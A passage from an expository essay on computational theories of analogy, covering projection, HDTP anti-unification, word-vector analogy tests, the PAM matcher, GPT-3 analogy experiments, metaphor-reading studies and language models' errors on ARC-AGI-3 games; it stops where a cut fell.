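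Projection in this sense differs from carrying over a candidate inference. When SME infers that a difference in temperature makes heat flow, it adds a statement about the coffee, the ice cube and the heat, which are already in the target description. The paintbrush team changed which things the description was about. An inference can still follow a projection. Once the gaps are described as channels, one can infer that their shape affects the flow, and then look at how the fibers bend.

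Copycat can also regroup its target, as it does with xyz, but it builds its groups from the letters of both strings and doesn't start from a finished description of one string.

### How concepts attach to experience

Way's main criticism is that Indurkhya never defines the cognitive relation, on which the rest of the theory depends. Logicians can specify what it means for a symbol to stand for an object, but that doesn't explain how a mind could make the link. Way also asks how a meaningless network could have come to fit the world. Spinner's concepts supposedly evolved through its dealings with the lines, and Way thinks that if they did, their structure must already have meant something.

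The missing mechanism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write a program. Spinner could try all 729 ways of applying three concepts to six patterns, but nobody could do that for a paintbrush, because there is no list of the things in a paintbrush that a concept might refer to.

*Projection* (Guerin, 2021) defines concepts and their interpretation in a form that a program can use. A concept is a hierarchy of parts, as a face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each element above the lowest level has a function that scores how well the parts below it stand in the right relation. An interpretation assigns pieces of data to the slots at the lowest level, possibly leaving some empty, and the program searches for an interpretation that scores well at the top.

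Suppose a blurry patch in a photograph scores 0.6 as a shadow and 0.4 as a mouth. A program that works strictly from the bottom up will label it a shadow and may miss the face. In Guerin's version of projection, the higher levels also affect how the parts are labeled, so the program can label the patch a mouth because it is below something that looks like a nose.

Some vision programs already work this way. One by Guy Ben-Yosef and colleagues interprets small image patches by looking for the contours, points and regions that its model of an object requires. Its average precision was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a neural network without this top-down step, though these 2018 results are poor evidence about today's networks. The program also mapped the contours of a horse's head onto a man-made object. Its designers treated such results as errors to eliminate, while Guerin sees them as visual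 analogies. Because the same process produces both new ways of seeing something and mistakes, a high score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Guerin had no working program for more abstract concepts. To understand "The speaker was meandering" for the first time, a program would have to search the target for something that could meander, such as the speaker's movements, pronunciation or choice of topics. It would also have to search the source, a winding river, for the relevant feature, which might be its speed, its changes of direction or the erosion it causes. Each search would depend on the other's results so far.

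Russell's program MAP imposes sources on abstract targets, but it uses only a small set of hand-written concepts. Given "news torpedoed his hope", it reduces "torpedo" to causing something to stop existing, with high force and high speed. Because hope is a mental state, it applies this meaning to the mental domain and produces roughly "news cause he stop hope", "intensely, suddenly", which is correct but not very poetic. The program works because Russell decided beforehand which parts of a verb's meaning can carry over to another domain.

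### Replacing differences with variables

Heuristic-driven theory projection (HDTP), from the University of Osnabrück, avoids the problem of experience by describing both situations in formal logic. It finds what they have in common by *anti-unification*, which replaces the terms that differ with variables. For example, f(a) and f(b) become f(X), with a record that X stands for a in the first and b in the second. If several patterns cover both statements, anti-unification looks for the most specific one.

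Gust and Kühnberger (2006), in *Explaining Effective Learning by Analogical Reasoning*, use HDTP to compare an electric circuit with water in pipes. It works the same way on a shortened version of the heat example:

```
source:
GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial))
FLOW(water, beaker, vial)
IF GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial))
   THEN FLOW(water, beaker, vial)

target:
GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
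FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube)
```

HDTP picks a statement from the target, finds one in the source that it can generalize with it, and repeats this for the other statements. The result is a third description, which covers both situations:

```
GREATER(F(X), F(Y))
FLOW(Z, X, Y)
```

F stands for pressure in the source and temperature in the target. X is the beaker or the coffee, Y is the vial or the ice cube, and Z is water or heat. HDTP reuses variables where it can, so X and Y appear in both lines and the beaker stays paired with the coffee.

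The simplest kind of anti-unification doesn't allow variables that replace functions, such as F. It would turn the comparison into GREATER(V, W) and lose the fact that both sides measure the same quantity. Allowing such variables without limit makes the method too complex, so *Restricted Higher-Order Anti-Unification for Analogy Making* (Krumnack, Schwering and colleagues, 2007) develops a restricted form.

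HDTP then takes the source statements that have no partner, in this case the IF–THEN rule, and rewrites them for the target. The rule becomes "if the coffee is warmer than the ice cube, heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube." The Osnabrück group calls this step projection too, but it is a candidate inference and leaves the objects in the target unchanged. *Structure Transfer* (2025) describes a more general method for this step, which can translate any statement from one system of description to another once someone has supplied the mapping.

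HDTP tests each statement that it carries over. If the source also states that water is a liquid and has weight, HDTP will propose that heat is a liquid and has weight. If the target description states that heat isn't a liquid, a theorem prover can find the contradiction, and HDTP drops that proposal. If the description contains nothing about weight, the other proposal passes. HDTP then has to consult what Gust and Kühnberger call an oracle, which answers questions about observable things. They compare it to a physicist doing an experiment, such as weighing an object before and after heating it. HDTP can therefore identify a claim like the ones behind caloric as something to test, but the answer has to come from outside the program.

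### A sock in place of a tongue

In these examples HDTP works on ready-made descriptions, which makes it more like SME than like Indurkhya's theory. Indurkhya and the Osnabrück group later tried to bring their approaches closer together. In *Interpreting Creative Visual Advertisements* (2009), Schwering, Kühnberger and colleagues extended HDTP to advertisements, such as one that shows a face with a sock in place of the tongue to sell chewing gum against bad breath.

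The extended version separates facts about how things look from everything else, and at first it matches only the looks. The sock and the tongue each fill a region of the picture, and each is in a mouth:

```
source:   shape(sock, region)     in(mouth, sock)
target:   shape(tongue, region)   in(mouth, tongue)
pattern:  shape(X, region)        in(mouth, X)
```

HDTP then carries over the stored facts that socks keep feet warm, provide comfort and smell bad. The oracle should reject warmth and comfort, which don't apply to tongues, and accept the smell. The result is a tongue that smells bad, which presumably makes the viewer want gum.

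This captures part of Indurkhya's idea, because the visual match lets HDTP connect two conceptually very different things. But the researchers deliberately listed no conceptual facts about tongues, reasoning that existing knowledge would only get in the way of a new interpretation. In Indurkhya's theory, setting aside the usual description is the difficult part, and here people did it by hand. The omission also leaves no conceptual facts for the proposals to contradict. To reject the idea that tongues keep feet warm, the oracle would need the knowledge the researchers left out, and Schwering and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a large database. They left the comparison with people's interpretations for later work.

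### Knowing when a source doesn't fit

Unlike matching finished descriptions, Indurkhya's theory explains where new parts, like the channels in the brush, come from and how the same target can support quite different structures. Even simple figures can be structured in more than one way. Schwering, Gust and colleagues point out in *Solving Geometric Proportional Analogies with the Analogy Model HDTP* that a geometric puzzle may have several equally correct answers, depending on how one conceives of the figures.

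Imposing the source may not be the only way to get these benefits. *Interpretation-driven mapping* (Grace, Gero and Saunders, 2014) presents a program called Idiom that searches for mappings and for new descriptions in parallel, with each search influencing the other. Idiom found visual analogies that it couldn't have found by matching its original descriptions, even though it treats the two objects alike and neither has to supply the concepts for the other.

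The largest gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain how a program should detect target resistance. A poor fit between some of the parts isn't enough to show it. The team was right to ignore the paintbrush's lack of a valve or motor, but French made a mistake when he ignored the faucets on the bidet. To tell these cases apart, a program would have to know which parts of the source need to fit, which depends on the purpose of the comparison.

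The programs in this section have only partial solutions. MAP checks the target against a short list of features, such as whether a thing is fluid or has a shape, and treats a mismatch as a sign that it has misread the sentence. HDTP can detect contradictions, but only by using facts that someone has given it. Gust and Kühnberger also suggest looking for conditions under which an analogy fails. Water in pipes, for example, behaves like electric current only while it flows smoothly.

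Comparing rival interpretations may be more promising. Guerin describes a program by Dileep George and colleagues that reads distorted, overlapping letters. Where an A overlaps a K, the lines may also look like a V. The V fits well enough, but the program rejects it because the A and the K already account for all the lines. This works because the program has a list of every letter that could be there, but nobody has a list of everything a paintbrush could be interpreted as.

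Even Spinner, which would detect a wrong prediction at the next puff, couldn't determine from that one error whether to apply its old concepts differently or add a new one. With four patterns, it could rule out projection by trying all 81 possibilities. But the parts of a real target can nearly always be regrouped in another way, so a program that imposes its source also needs a rule for when to stop trying.

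## Learning analogy from data

All the programs described so far contain a procedure designed for making analogies. On the fifth view, a machine doesn't need one. It may become able to make analogies just by learning enough about how people use words. The first popular evidence for this was simple arithmetic on words.

### Paris minus France plus Italy

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google trained small neural networks on up to 6 billion words of news to predict words from nearby words. Training gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Nobody labels the relations between words, but one can often complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to ?" by computing *b* − *a* + *c* from their vectors and taking the word with the nearest vector.

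In 1973, David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that the four terms of a good analogy form a parallelogram. Little came of the idea until researchers applied it to word vectors, as Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) recount in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose France is at (1, 1), Paris at (1, 3) and Italy at (4, 1). To complete "France is to Paris as Italy is to ?", we compute:

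```
Paris − France + Italy = (1, 3) − (1, 1) + (4, 1) = (4, 3)
```

The step from France to Paris is (0, 2), and the method takes the same step from Italy. If Rome is at (4, 3), or at least closer to it than any other word, the answer is Rome. (This example uses ordinary distance. Mikolov and colleagues compared the angles between vectors.)

Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of 14 kinds, including capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses, and counted only the exact word as correct. Their best vectors, with 1,000 numbers per word, got 65.6 percent right. Guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would have scored almost zero, so this was impressive for a method with no matcher. Errors from a smaller set of vectors included "copper is to Cu as uranium is to plutonium" and "Microsoft is to Ballmer, then its chief executive, as Google is to Yahoo." In both, the answer is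 related to the third word, but not in the way the first pair is related.

### The words left out

Mikolov and colleagues improved the method's results by discarding the three question words before looking for the nearest word. For example, suppose that Rome is at (6, 1) instead. The sum is still (4, 3), which is 2 units from Italy and about 2.8 from Rome. Without the exclusion, the method would answer that France is to Paris as Italy is to Italy. With Italy excluded, the answer is Rome, as long as no other word is closer. But the step from Italy to Rome is at right angles to the step from France to Paris, so the method gets the right answer only because Rome is near Italy.

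When Tal Linzen tested real vectors in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) and allowed the question words as answers, the nearest word was *c* in 93 percent of cases and *b* in another 5 percent. With the question words excluded, accuracy averaged 60 percent but ranged from 13 to 90 percent depending on the relation.

Linzen also tried ignoring *a* and *b* and answering with the nearest neighbor of *c*. This got 24 percent right on average and 70 percent on plurals, because a singular noun's nearest neighbor is usually its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". On plurals, even taking the step in the opposite direction got 45 percent right. Linzen acknowledges that people wouldn't answer "Italy" either, but a filter added to the search is not evidence of how the vectors are arranged.

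So do word vectors contain relations at all? Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found a better way to check. They compared the steps between true pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with the steps between shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. The shuffling is necessary because countries tend to be in one region of the space and capitals in another, so any step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction. Their consistency score is 1 if the true steps are always more parallel than the shuffled ones and 0.5 if there is no difference. These are the results for a standard set of Google's vectors:

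| Type of relation | Correct, question words excluded | Correct, question words allowed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 69% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Word formation, such as adding "un-" | 16% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| Facts, such as capitals and animal sounds | 20% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms and opposites | 6% | 0.6% | 0.54 |

(The two scores for facts are about the same, presumably because the right answer is sometimes one of the question words, as when two countries share a language.)

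The regularities are therefore strong for grammar but weak for meaning, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about analogies. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), later language models also generally did worse on purely semantic analogies than on sets that included grammatical ones.

### Learned relations, designed matcher

Even a perfect score on questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*" wouldn't show that a program can map one situation onto another, because the format already specifies that *a* goes with *c* and *b* with *d*. *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks* (Lu, Ichien and Holyoak, 2022) makes this point and presents a system that learns relations from data, then finds the correspondences with a matcher that is designed rather than learned.

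BART, the part that learns relations, is trained on 135 of them, such as part and whole or contrast. For each relation, it gets word pairs, typically about 20 that are examples of the relation and about 70 that aren't. It also works out the reverse of each relation, for a total of 270. Given a new pair, such as *love* and *hate*, BART estimates the probability that each relation holds, and these probabilities form a vector for the relation between the two words. BART also estimates how likely the first word is to play the first role in each relation, which gives another 270 numbers. Because relations are represented as vectors, two of them can be somewhat alike, whereas SME by default matches two relations only if someone has given them the same name.

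The matcher, PAM, represents each situation as a network, with word vectors for the concepts and BART's vectors for the links between them. It looks for the mapping with the highest score, which is roughly:

```
score = sum of  m(i, i′) × m(j, j′) × similarity of relation i–j to relation i′–j′
        + α × sum of  m(i, i′) × similarity of word i to word i′
```

Here *i* and *j* are words in the source, *i*′ and *j*′ are words in the target, and *m*(*i*, *i*′) is the probability that *i* corresponds to *i*′. The first sum rewards pairing *i* with *i*′ and *j* with *j*′ when the relation between *i* and *j* is similar to the relation between *i*′ and *j*′. The second rewards pairing similar words, and *α* sets its weight.

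PAM starts with every pairing equally likely. In each round, it raises the probabilities of pairings that fit well with the others, then rescales them so that the probabilities for each word add up to 1. Over 500 rounds, the probabilities move toward 0 or 1. One-to-one matching is thus a soft constraint, as it was in Holyoak's earlier program ACME.

Lu and colleagues tested PAM on 20 problems from *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008), in which Peter Turney reduced ten science analogies and ten common metaphors to short lists of words. For example, one problem is to match *solar system, sun, planet, mass, attracts, revolves, gravity* with *atom, nucleus, electron, charge, attracts, revolves, electromagnetism*. PAM got 85 percent of the correspondences right, compared with 88 percent for people. Turney's own program, which learned its relations from patterns in a large body of text,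 got 92 percent.

Even without the relations, PAM got 77 percent just by matching similar words. Adding the relations raised its score on metaphors from 77 to 90 percent, but on science analogies only from 78 to 79 percent. The word lists also help somewhat, because somebody chose which words to include, and *attracts* and *revolves* appear on both sides of the atom problem.

PAM did better on a test that depends more on relations, such as matching *weapon, gun, rifle* with *mammal, dog, beagle*. It got 83 percent of the problems completely right, compared with 74 percent for people. Versions that represented a relation as the difference between two word vectors, as in the Paris example, did much worse.

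### GPT-3 against the students

Other researchers dropped the matcher and trained neural networks directly on analogy problems. One set of puzzles modeled on Raven's matrices contains 1.42 million problems, whereas a person taking Raven's test gets only brief instructions. Networks trained this way reached human level on similar puzzles, but Lu and colleagues note that they fell well short of people when the content changed even modestly.

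In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu therefore asked whether a language model could solve analogies without any such training. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 and became the strongest early case that one could. Holyoak had spent decades designing matchers.

The researchers mainly tested text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The original GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and was trained on over 400 billion pieces of text to predict the next piece. OpenAI further trained text-davinci-003 on computer code and on responding to instructions. The researchers compared it with people, mostly college students, on four kinds of task.

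The first was a text version of Raven's matrices, with digits in place of shapes. Here is one of the problems:

```
[5 9 3]  [8 9 2]  [1 9 7]
[8 4 7]  [1 4 3]  [5 4 2]
[1 2 2]  [5 2 7]  [  ?  ]
```

The middle digit stays the same within each row. The left digits in each row are 1, 5 and 8 in some order, and the right digits are 2, 3 and 7, so the answer is 8 2 3. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of problem, though the best student got everything right. When both had to produce the answer themselves, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students'. If the students had solved 60 percent of a set of problems, that ratio would put GPT-3 at about 74 percent.

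The second task was a harder version of the letter-string puzzles that Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote for Copycat. The target might be in reverse order, have doubled letters or have an x after each letter, and some problems combined up to three such changes. GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.76 times those of 57 students, mainly because it did better on problems with no such changes. It also did well when the target was made of words. For example, if "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "cold cool warm" changes to "cold cool hot". But it did worse when the researchers left out the introductory phrase "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the problem as an ordinary sentence.

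The third task was verbal analogies, such as whether *love* is to *hate* as *rich* is to *poor* or to *wealthy*. GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on three sets of questions and did slightly worse on a fourth.

The fourth task used stories, including the one about Karla the hawk. GPT-3 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a source story. Both contained similar events, but only one had the same causes and effects as the source. When the characters were similar to those in the source, GPT-3 chose correctly more often than chance. When the characters were different, as with the country called Zerdia, its results were not clearly better than guessing. The 54 students did far better overall. GPT-3's odds of being right were 0.37 times theirs, and 15 of the students made no mistakes. GPT-4 was nearly perfect with similar characters and did better than chance with different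 ones.

### A tumor and some gumballs

Webb and colleagues also tested, more informally, whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem. In the problem, a doctor wants to destroy a tumor with radiation, but a ray strong enough to destroy it would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. People seldom think of this on their own, but they do better after reading about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, because a whole army on one road would set off mines.

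Without the story, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumor. With the story, it found the solution and correctly paired the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it suggested the injection again, but it found the solution once they told it to consider the stories. People show the same pattern. GPT-3 may have remembered the solution, since the problem is famous and it could name the year and journal of the original study. It also succeeded with less well-known source stories, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

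The other problem was to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. In the original experiment, children were more likely to find a solution after hearing about a genie who moved jewels between two bottles. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that made no mechanical sense, though when asked, it could list the main correspondences between the genie's problem and the gumball problem. Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 lacked physical reasoning rather than the ability to map. That is plausible, but it also means that listing the correspondences correctly doesn't guarantee a usable inference.

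### Why "emergent"?

Webb and colleagues called the ability emergent because GPT-3 had been trained to predict text and, as far as they knew, not to solve analogies. They wrote the digit problems themselves, so those problems couldn't have been in the training data. They argued that GPT-3 gained the ability because human language is full of analogies, and a system probably has to be able to follow them to predict language accurately.

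The ability still depended on the model's training data. An earlier version with extra training on computer code did well on digits and letter strings, which look rather like code, but was near chance on verbal analogies. The original GPT-3, without the extra code, did relatively well on verbal analogies. Webb and colleagues also describe the ability as "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence", since the model learned from text written by people, and learning analogy this way requires a source that can already make analogies.

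### Both situations in one context

A language model receives an analogy as a single piece of text, called its context, such as "Fido chased Fluffy, so Fluffy hid. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky, so". The model splits the text into short pieces and turns each into a vector. It then updates the vectors in a series of layers using attention, an operation that lets information from one part of the text affect another. Finally, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Ideally, "Squeaky" gets a high probability.

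The model never has to explicitly record that Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky. It has no separate mapping stage, no score for a mapping as a whole, and no built-in rule against mapping Fluffy to two things. If its answers obey the one-to-one constraint, that is because of what it learned in training.

Webb and colleagues point out that attention computes how similar pairs of vectors are, and that similarity guides the choice of correspondences in designed matchers like PAM too. Attention also uses one set of vectors to look up another, which might allow the network to keep a role, such as the chaser, separate from whoever fills it. Webb and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 does any mapping, and only studies of what happens inside such networks can settle that.

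People who hold the learning view infer from GPT-3's success that a machine can solve many analogies without a built-in matcher. This seems right, and it seriously challenges anyone who thought such a machine was impossible. They also point to similarities between GPT-3's errors and people's. On letter strings, the kinds of problem that were hard for GPT-3 tended to be hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.7. But this is weaker evidence that the two work alike, because a problem with more changes to track would be harder for almost any method.

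The result also doesn't show how far the ability extends. Hodel and West argue in *Response* (2023) that the tests couldn't establish a general ability to reason about new problems, and Webb and colleagues replied with further experiments in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). In the original study, the digit problems came as separate symbols, so GPT-3 didn't have to pick out objects in a picture. The researchers also always supplied the source. GPT-3 had no memory of earlier episodes to search, and once they cleared the story about the general from its context, it again proposed injecting the tumor.

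### Washington, Seoul and Ottawa

Most of these tests have one right answer per question. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, wrote 1,210 questions in which all four options are reasonable. In one, the task is to choose the pair most like *Washington : United States* from *Seoul : South Korea*, *Moroni : Comoros*, *Kingstown : Saint Vincent* and *Ottawa : Canada*. Every option pairs a capital with its country, so the choice depends on what else one considers important.

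Das and Balke made three answer keys. In the first, the correct answer is the pair that shares the most relations with the original, with important relations weighted more heavily. In the second, it is the pair that appears in the most similar sentences on Wikipedia. In the third, it is the most typical example of the relation, as measured with word vectors. For the Washington question, the first key gives Seoul and the third gives Ottawa, which GPT-4.1 also chose.

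The table shows how often some of the models agreed with each key when they got no further instructions. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Model | Shared relations | Similar sentences | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 48% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29% | 44% | 48% |

Even when the instructions explained how to compare the relations, no model agreed with the first key more than 36 percent of the time. Das and Balke conclude that the models rely on typical examples and surface associations more than on relations. This casts doubt on the view that models succeed on ordinary analogy questions by comparing relations. GPT-4 beat people by a wide margin on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but a preference for familiar pairs might be enough to answer some of those questions correctly.

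But the first key is open to question. GPT-4.1 listed the relations and ranked their importance. Das and Balke compared its rankings with those of seven experts, but only on 12 pairs, all of them countries and their capitals. The agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.56 between the experts and paid online workers, so people seem to disagree about which relations matter most. The key also adds up shared relations one by one, so it doesn't measure systematicity. The models' choices differed from this key, but that doesn't make them mistakes, since Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

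## Where the mapping starts and what happens when the source does not fit

SME starts from both situations at once, while a program that imposes a source starts from the source. LISA, its successor DORA and Mark Keane's Incremental Analogy Machine (IAM) fall in between. They compare two finished descriptions, as SME does, but they start with some structure in one and then search for its counterpart in the other.

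Gentner and Forbus describe two ways of keeping the search small. SME considers only pairs of statements with the same or nearly the same relation, while the other programs work on only a little of one situation at a time. IAM goes furthest in working piece by piece. It makes even its local matches one at a time, so it has to backtrack when an early one turns out badly. However, it can match "Fido eats Kibbles" with "John loves New York", which SME can't do by default.

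The main argument for aligning first is that nobody has to know the point of a comparison in advance. Forbus and colleagues point out that people walking through a city notice a pair of twins without looking for them. Children who compare two things sometimes see a pattern they hadn't seen in either alone. It is hard to see how a program could make such a discovery if it had to choose what to carry over before comparing anything.

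### Suburbs and parasites

The two approaches make different predictions about a metaphor like "Some suburbs are parasites." If people start from the source, they first work out what is typical of parasites, such as living off a host and harming it, and then look for that in suburbs. With "Some parasites are suburbs", they would look for typical features of suburbs, such as houses and commuters, in parasites. One sentence should therefore make more sense than the other almost as soon as people begin to understand them.

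If people align the two concepts first, they begin with the same match whether the sentence compares suburbs to parasites or parasites to suburbs, because both depend on something larger. The order matters only afterwards, when people either infer that a suburb harms its city or try to find something about suburbs that would help them understand parasites.

Wolff and Gentner (2011), in *Structure-Mapping in Metaphor Comprehension*, tested this by giving students very little time to judge each sentence. They used 32 metaphors that make sense in one order, such as "Some lawyers are sponges" and "Some salesmen are bulldozers." Other students, shown both orders side by side, had chosen the forward one 92 percent of the time. In the experiments, each sentence stayed on the screen for a fixed time of at least 500 milliseconds. The student then had up to 400 milliseconds to press a key for "comprehensible"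 or "incomprehensible."

For comparison, some sentences were literally true, such as "Some birds are robins," and others were scrambled metaphors, such as "Some rumors are jails." The table shows how often students judged each kind comprehensible.

| Experiment | Time on screen (milliseconds) | Literal | Forward metaphor | Reversed metaphor | Scrambled metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 95% | 52% | 37% | 5% |
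| 1 | 1,800 | 98% | 63% | 32% | 7% |
| 2 | 600 | 88% | 39% | 36% | 17% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 99% | 52% | 35% | 6% |
| 3 | 500 | 75% | 36% | 37% | 21% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 94% | 55% | 29% | 11% |

At 500 and 600 milliseconds, students accepted forward and reversed metaphors about equally often. They accepted both kinds more often than scrambled metaphors and less often than literal statements, so they weren't just guessing. At 1,600 milliseconds they clearly preferred the forward order, mostly because they accepted more forward metaphors. Acceptance of the reversed ones stayed between 29 and 37 percent. One would expect this pattern if both orders start from the same match and only the forward one leads to a useful inference.

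Wolff and Gentner found no sign of another possible explanation, that "rumor" and "virus" go together in people's memories in a way that "rumor" and "jail" don't. On a statistical measure of how closely words are associated in text, the metaphor pairs scored 0.058 and the scrambled pairs 0.037, compared with 0.461 for the literal pairs. Students also recognized a word about as quickly after its partner from a metaphor (533 milliseconds) as after its partner from a scrambled one (529).

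An earlier experiment by Wolff and Gentner supports the same conclusion. People judging whether statements were literally true took longer to reject metaphors like "Some jobs are jails" than ordinary falsehoods like "Some birds are apples." Reversed metaphors slowed them down just as much.

These results count against theories in which the two words play different roles from the start. Sam Glucksberg and colleagues, for example, proposed that "My surgeon is a butcher" puts the surgeon in a category that butchers typify, such as people who cut flesh crudely.

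### Metaphors that take longer

A defender of imposition could first reply that the early result is only a failure to find a difference in noisy data. At 500 milliseconds, students missed the deadline on more than 40 percent of the metaphors. But Wolff and Gentner got the same result in two experiments, and they also found all the differences they had predicted. During practice, the computer told students they were wrong whenever they accepted a reversed metaphor. This may have widened the gap at the later deadline, but it makes the absence of a gap at the early deadline more surprising.

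A better answer is that people may choose the source by what makes sense rather than by grammar. Someone who sees "parasites" and "suburbs" for half a second might treat parasites as the source whichever word comes first, and notice only later when the sentence has it backwards. They would then be mapping in one direction from the start, even though the two sentences seemed equally good. LISA could work this way, since either situation can be its driver. The experiments changed the order of the words, but that may not have changed where people started.

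It is also unclear what students were aligning so early. Half of the metaphors compared things that share many relations, such as lawyers and sponges, and half compared things that share fewer, such as teachers and sponges. If the early judgments come from matching relations, students should accept more of the first kind. At 500 milliseconds they accepted 33 percent of the first kind and 40 percent of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. At 1,600 milliseconds they accepted 53 and 31 percent. Wolff and Gentner cite other research in which shared relations took time to have an effect, so the delay doesn't rule out their account, but the early match could be quite crude.

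The most important answer is that these experiments don't test metaphors that create new similarities. They use words like "sponge" and "parasite", which already have familiar figurative meanings, and people can understand the metaphors within a few seconds. The team that compared a paintbrush to a pump had to find the channels between the fibers first, which takes longer than 500 milliseconds. Indurkhya himself regards imposition as a late resort, so people may well align first and impose later. The experiments therefore neither contradict nor support the theory.

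Alignment can also teach people something new without any imposition. *Metaphor and Knowledge Change* (Gentner and Wolff, 2000) describes a magazine article about government control of research that compared science to a flashlight. Both reach only a limited area, so it matters a great deal who points them. Readers already knew that science is limited and that governments try to steer it, and the metaphor connected these two facts. The pump metaphor, by contrast, led the team to facts that weren't in their description.

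### Does the direction of mapping matter?

There is also evidence that mapping itself has a direction when people aren't rushed. LISA does better when statements that belong together in the driver fire together. Kubose, Holyoak and Hummel used this in *Asymmetries in Analogical Mapping* (1997) to predict that mapping from a situation with causal connections to one without them would be more accurate than the reverse. Both people and LISA showed this asymmetry. Causal connections in the second situation helped only if the first situation had them too.

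Kubose and colleagues considered this prediction unique to LISA, but SME may make it too, because its last stage isn't fully symmetric. When water is the source for heat, SME selects pressure over diameter only because of the CAUSE statement about water. When heat is the source, the source has no such statement. So the result is evidence against a matcher that is symmetric throughout, but not clearly against one that is symmetric only in its early stages.

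Order matters too, as the puzzle about boys and dogs suggested. *Constraints on Analogical Mapping* compared people's performance with the predictions of ACME, SME and IAM in two experiments. Only IAM predicted both results, including an effect of order. Forbus and colleagues reply that IAM depends too heavily on order, since people later overrule some of their early matches between objects. They have also changed SME so it can extend a mapping as new facts arrive. The evidence favors an early stage that treats both situations alike, followed by a slower one in which order and direction matter.

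### Four responses to a misfit

Where a program starts also affects how easily it can get out of a bad mapping. Suppose someone who thinks of heat as a fluid weighs a metal bar before and after heating it and finds no difference. Heat, unlike water, apparently has no weight. There are four main ways to handle this mismatch.

The easiest response to a mismatch is to drop the part of the source that doesn't fit and keep the rest. SME needs no special procedure for this, because rejecting a candidate inference leaves the mapping unchanged. The risk is that other parts of the analogy depend on the dropped part. In the analogy between water flow and heat flow, the water's weight creates the pressure in the beaker, and pressure corresponds to temperature. Anyone who decides that heat has no weight should therefore also ask what replaces weight in explaining temperature.

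One can also keep the match but describe it more abstractly. Saying that heat and water both pass from one place to another does not imply that heat is a substance. Gentner and Forbus give the example "Fido raced around after Fluffy. Likewise, Mary repeatedly texted Fred." Racing after someone and texting them are different relations, but both are ways of pursuing someone.

Abstraction weakens inferences. If Fluffy hid from Fido under a sofa, Fred may have done something to avoid Mary, but he probably didn't get under a sofa. A sufficiently general relation will fit almost anything, so SME accepts only a close common category. Copycat's ready-made links between concepts set a similar limit.

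Testing the inference, as PHINEAS did with its theory of heat, is often the only way to find the misfit. Testing takes more effort than the other responses and requires access to the target. A failed test doesn't show which part of the mapping is wrong. SME's support scores can help decide what to test. If one pairing turns out bad, the program using SME can forbid that pairing and have SME produce a new mapping.

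The last resort is to abandon the mapping, or even the source. Because SME aligns first, it can discard its mappings and build new ones from the kernels it already has, whereas IAM has to go back through its matches and undo them.

People can also switch mappings, but it takes them time. In an experiment that Forbus and colleagues describe, people read about a debate one sentence at a time. The last sentence described the opponent as "far behind him at the finish line". People read it more slowly when the earlier sentences had compared the debate to a war than when they had compared it to a race, so they had apparently kept the war mapping in mind as they read.

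Forbus and colleagues didn't give SME a rule for when to start over, because they think that depends on the task. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decision to another program. If that program drops every fact that doesn't fit, it will never detect that it has the wrong source, but if it gives up at the first such fact, it will abandon good sources too. Two language models recently made mistakes similar to these while playing unfamiliar games.

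### Tetris, Frogger and Pong

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small, turn-based games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that tests AI. Players see which actions are available, but have to work out what the actions do and what the goal is by trying things. A familiar game is a natural source for an analogy, and every move provides new facts about the target, the new game. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes compared with the median person who completed the same level.

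People can play these games without training. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, in which at least two people solved each game. Language models did much worse in spring 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

To find out why, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout or Pong. They then wasted actions that would have made sense in the old game. For example, GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout. Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 solved it.

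The source didn't have to be a famous game. In ka59, Opus took its own misunderstanding of the first level and applied it to the second:

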